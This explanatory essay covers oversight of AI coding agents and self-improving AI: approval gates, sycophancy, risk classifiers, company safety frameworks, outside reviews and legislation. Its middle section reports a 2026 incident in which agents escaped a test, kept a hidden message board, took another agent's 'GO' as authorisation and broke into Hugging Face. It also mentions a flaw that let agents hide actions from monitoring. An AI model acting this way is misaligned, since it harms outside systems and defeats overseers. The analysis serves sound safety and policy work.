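An engineer and a model can also reinforce each other's confidence in a change that neither has checked. Suppose the engineer asks the model whether a change is safe, in a way that suggests the hoped-for answer, and the model gives that answer. The engineer, now more confident, writes in the project notes that the change has passed a safety review. The model later reads the notes and treats the matter as settled.

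Farquhar and colleagues note that training on human ratings can make a model sycophantic, saying what users probably want to hear. Their method still gives a model a reason to persuade the overseer that an action will turn out well. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make this kind of cheating more likely. This complicates approval gates in general, since reviewers usually want an explanation first.

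People and AI systems can shift each other's beliefs. In experiments published in 2024, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot asked people whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and found a slight bias towards "sad". An AI system trained on their answers had a stronger bias, and new participants who interacted with that system became more biased themselves, often without realising how much it had influenced them. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that a chatbot that agrees readily and adapts to the conversation can strengthen a user's mistaken belief, and that the user's next message then gives the chatbot more to agree with. The paper considers people with mental health conditions most at risk, especially if they are isolated.

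Neither studied engineers approving an agent's work, and an engineer can usually look at the code. But 75 seconds isn't long enough to read much code, so a reviewer under that kind of time pressure will probably rely on the summary.

### Making approval worth something

The most obvious practical solution to some of these problems is to ask people for approval less often and about more important things. For Claude Code, a classifier sorts each change by risk, as @IT describes. Changes to documentation or to features that only staff can use need no human approval once they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. A second classifier can require human approval even when the first didn't, and changes to some parts of the code always need it.

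Suppose 32 of the team's 320 daily changes are high-risk. Reviewing those properly takes 320 of its 400 minutes and leaves time to check eight of the other 288 at random. This is much better than glancing at all 320. But if the software wrongly sorts a dangerous change as low-risk, the chance that a person will review it is less than 3%, so the sorting is one of the most important safety decisions in the system. It shouldn't depend on how the agent describes the change, because a dangerous change can have a description that sounds harmless, such as "match the reference version". A rule requiring approval for anything that affects monitoring, credentials or access would have sent the second OpenAI case to a person, provided the software checked the code rather than the description.

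Reviewers also need evidence from a source other than the agent. In that case, a list of monitored programs before and after the change, generated by a separate system, would have answered the user's question in seconds. An alert whenever a change removes or reverses a safety test would have helped too. Companies could test their reviewers by occasionally inserting dangerous requests, as Anthropic's vendor did. If reviewers miss most of these requests, adding another approval step is unlikely to help much.

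Making actions reversible reduces the harm from mistakes that get through. The agent clearing space on the server could move the backups to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them. Anthropic usually releases new behaviour in Claude Code to its own staff first and can switch it off without shipping a new version. Reversibility helps less with information. Someone can turn a suppressed alert back on but cannot go back and respond to what it would have reported, and nobody can recall a leaked file.

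Refusal has to be the default for actions like these. Claude Code's automated check will never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave the mode that uses this check or run the command themselves. OpenAI plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work its agents launch, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. Such a rule doesn't depend on a person noticing in time that a monitor is missing.

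Refusing by default will also stop a lot of harmless work, and people tend to turn off approval steps they find too annoying, as many Claude Code users did. A strict default therefore probably has to be limited to a short list of actions, and someone other than the agent and its user has to be able to keep it on.

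## Outside review of developers and rules for self-improvement

The person who can overrule both an AI agent and its user usually works for the agent's developer, so they may be independent of the AI system but not of the company. They rely on the company's logs, work to its launch dates, and often own its shares. This may matter little when they are deciding whether one code change is safe, but it matters much more when they are deciding whether the company should stop training its best model.

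### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test measured how well agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave notes for one another on a shared server. They also used that server to reach the internet, where they looked for answers on other companies' systems.

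The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes, 93% were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already obtained the answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, and some went on attacking Hugging Face for days. The grader did not check this, so the extra attacks could not have raised their scores.

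At one point, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, paused, and asked for approval. Another agent inside the loop posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face a day later.

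OpenAI had earlier evidence, though. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity crashed the shared server. OpenAI's security team closed one route and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. The leaders of that response didn't know about the board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.

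OpenAI also had software that reads models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

Hugging Face had its own logs and a strong reason to examine them, but an outside reviewer who sees only what the developer has already noticed has neither. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report.

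Anthropic had a smaller failure of the same kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and reported three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

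### What triggers a company's own rules

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a written policy on what to do as AI takes over AI research. The OpenAI entries in the table come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind entry comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

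| Developer | What triggers the rule | What must then happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule it |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
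| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | A strong argument that the risks are under control | Senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

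OpenAI's "Critical" level is reached either by a research agent that outperforms human scientists or by a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The drawback of the second test is the time needed to confirm the speedup. If that takes three months, the company will by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

The developers wrote these thresholds, judge whether they have crossed them, and can change them. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a revised threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards, so one company's lower standards could lead another to lower its own.

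The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic's policy is more a plan than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. Zvi considers its most significant parts to be the regular risk reports, a published safety roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board or the trust can veto a major advance.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the third version of the policy dropped earlier promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Flexibility helps when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it also means that, now that Anthropic has met its threshold for AI-driven progress, what follows depends largely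 on the company's own judgement.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's case, made in its August report, that as of July its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

Anthropic had based that case on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a useful extra reading but not an external check.

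METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. This matters for self-improvement because if a model is safe only because it can't do much damage, its good record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. Someone has to judge the risk again for each new model.

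Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Passing an assessment is stronger evidence of safety if the method could have detected a higher risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes its assessment 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1%. If a dangerous model passes 60% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 7%. The published result would be the same in both cases.

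METR had been more critical of an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

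### How much can outside reviewers see?

Later reviews gave METR more access, but on varying terms.

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Anthropic's case on automated research, November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
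| OpenAI's monitoring system, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose that it had |

The OpenAI review shows that closer access can reveal flaws. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work on OpenAI's premises for three weeks, with an escort and a company computer. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

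Companies have a reason to limit reviewers' access, because a reviewer who works inside several of them could carry secrets from one to another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has already assessed the risk from AI agents used inside four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

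Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it had to meet the standards of independence that apply to accountants.

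METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties don't prevent it from disagreeing with Anthropic. The objection about authority remains, because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, doesn't have the power of the state behind it. It can tell the public that an argument is weak, and a company that cares about its reputation may respond, but it can't stop a training run.

### What the law requires

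California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must report such incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

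Reporting deadlines have limited use when a company is slow to realise what has happened. Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect its models to the intrusion until 20 July. A 72-hour deadline starting from that discovery would have expired on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident.

The policy analyst Dean Ball examines both laws in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). The laws cover catastrophic risks, including loss of control, from a developer's internal use of its models, so they apply to AI research inside companies. But they let developers choose their own safeguards, and neither provides a way to verify in advance that a company is following its framework. Early drafts required audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

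Ball gives an example of the problem this causes. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI is legally bound to follow its own safety policy, but the policy is ambiguous in places. No trusted body exists to settle what it means, so the two sides argued in public.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. If the pace of progress at the leading companies keeps doubling, a yearly audit could cover several generations of models.

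Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

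Article 14 would do little about self-improvement even if it applied today, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing, but not AI research. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks.

None of these laws requires developers to get approval before they use an AI system to improve itself or build another. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends human oversight, but following the framework is voluntary.

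### Requiring approval for self-improvement

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several limits that AI should not cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems with similar or greater abilities, without explicit human approval and assistance.

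The effect of such a rule would depend on what needs approval. If every AI-written change to training software counted as self-improvement, Anthropic's reviewers would face a large share of the 30,000 daily changes that they already can't read properly. The rule would be more practical if it covered only a few major steps, such as starting a large training run or letting a new model work on its successor.

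Who gives the approval also matters. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already decide which major projects go ahead, so on a loose reading both companies may already comply with the Beijing statement. National Law Review proposes that firms document a person's approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. A named senior person would answer for each highly autonomous system and have the authority to pause it, much as brokerage firms name the people who supervise their trading software. This would make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else was responsible, but the named person would still work for the developer.

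In *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, Worley wanted the moratorium on autonomous systems to apply especially to AI that improves itself or trains other AI, and guessed that it might make the world 20% safer. One commenter called the idea a non-starter because it improves safety by making AI less capable. Worley replied that most proposals for AI safety policy do this, and that the aim was to make people slightly safer, not to solve the problem. The moratorium would set companies back much more today than in 2024, because they now depend on AI for much of their research. It would also exempt systems with a human in the loop, so a company could avoid it by using a reviewer who approves everything.

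### Who should set the standard?

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that company policies should become mandatory safety standards that developers must meet before continuing to build more capable models. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. He also writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

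Ball doubts that regulators could write good standards. He thinks nobody yet knows what the best safeguards are, that more advanced AI will change both what is possible and what is desirable, and that officials who tried to write detailed rules now would probably make safety worse. He would instead have private organisations, under federal oversight, verify that developers do what they say. An insurer could require this verification before covering a developer's legal liability.

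Ball acknowledges that the verifiers could become too close to the industry, cost new companies too much, or become a formality. He also discloses that he advises organisations working on AI verification and holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. His proposal would address the most obvious gap in the Californian and New York laws, but it would hold companies only to their own promises, so a developer with a weak policy could pass.

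One reply to Ball is that regulators don't have to specify the safeguards. They could prohibit certain outcomes, such as a system escaping its permitted environment, entering other systems without authorisation or misleading its overseers, and leave each firm to show how it prevents them. National Law Review suggests this approach because technical rules would quickly become outdated. Outcome-based rules would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but they would work less well for a fault that passes unnoticed from one model to its successor, because there may be no visible event to prohibit.

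David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and argued that the problem goes deeper than rules or new laws. In an essay quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he says the industry needs to talk about its culture. The events before the Hugging Face breach partly support this, since a company can have a rule about escalating warnings and still employ people who don't recognise a warning. But outsiders can check whether a company followed a rule much more easily than they can check its culture.

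Regulators would also need basic information they don't have. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, looked for policies that would work whether AI progress turns out to be fast or slow. They point out that companies don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. A threshold based on automation is hard to enforce without these figures. Companies could report them before anyone decides what the limit should be.

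### Could developers agree to pause?

Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would take agreement among well-resourced companies in several countries. The companies would have to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides whether the conditions have been met.

The hardest part is verification. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use chips that also have many ordinary purposes. Suppose a company would gain G by secretly continuing and lose L if inspectors caught it, and they would catch it with probability d. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

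d > G / (G + L)

If a company would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all violations to deter it. If taking the lead in AI is worth nine times the penalty, they need to catch more than 90%. Governments can lower the required detection rate by raising the penalty, but a company that expects to gain a decisive lead may not be deterred by any fine.

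The Council on Foreign Relations calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. Anthropic agrees that it would be difficult. The company cites the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that there won't be that much time for AI.

Some sceptics doubt that competitors would try. One told Scientific American that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. According to the article, Anthropic made its proposal days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and some critics suspect the proposal is a business strategy. A company with a commercial motive can still be right about the risk, but the motive is a good reason not to let it decide alone whether the conditions for a pause have been met.

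A company can pause on its own immediately. Anthropic argues that this would mostly change which company is ahead, without creating the wider agreement that is missing. But a limited pause can still be useful. OpenAI used its pause after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its security without waiting for a treaty, although it did this only after its models had attacked another company.

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), a member of the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, argues that developers should probably slow down before the next such incident, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. Speaking only for himself, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Readers who think that figure is far too high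 could still accept his argument for preparing now, since a company can't put these safeguards in place during an emergency.

Britain is seeking an international agreement less demanding than a pause. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the prime minister's office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so for now neither the compact nor a law would require a developer in Britain to ask permission before an AI system builds its successor.
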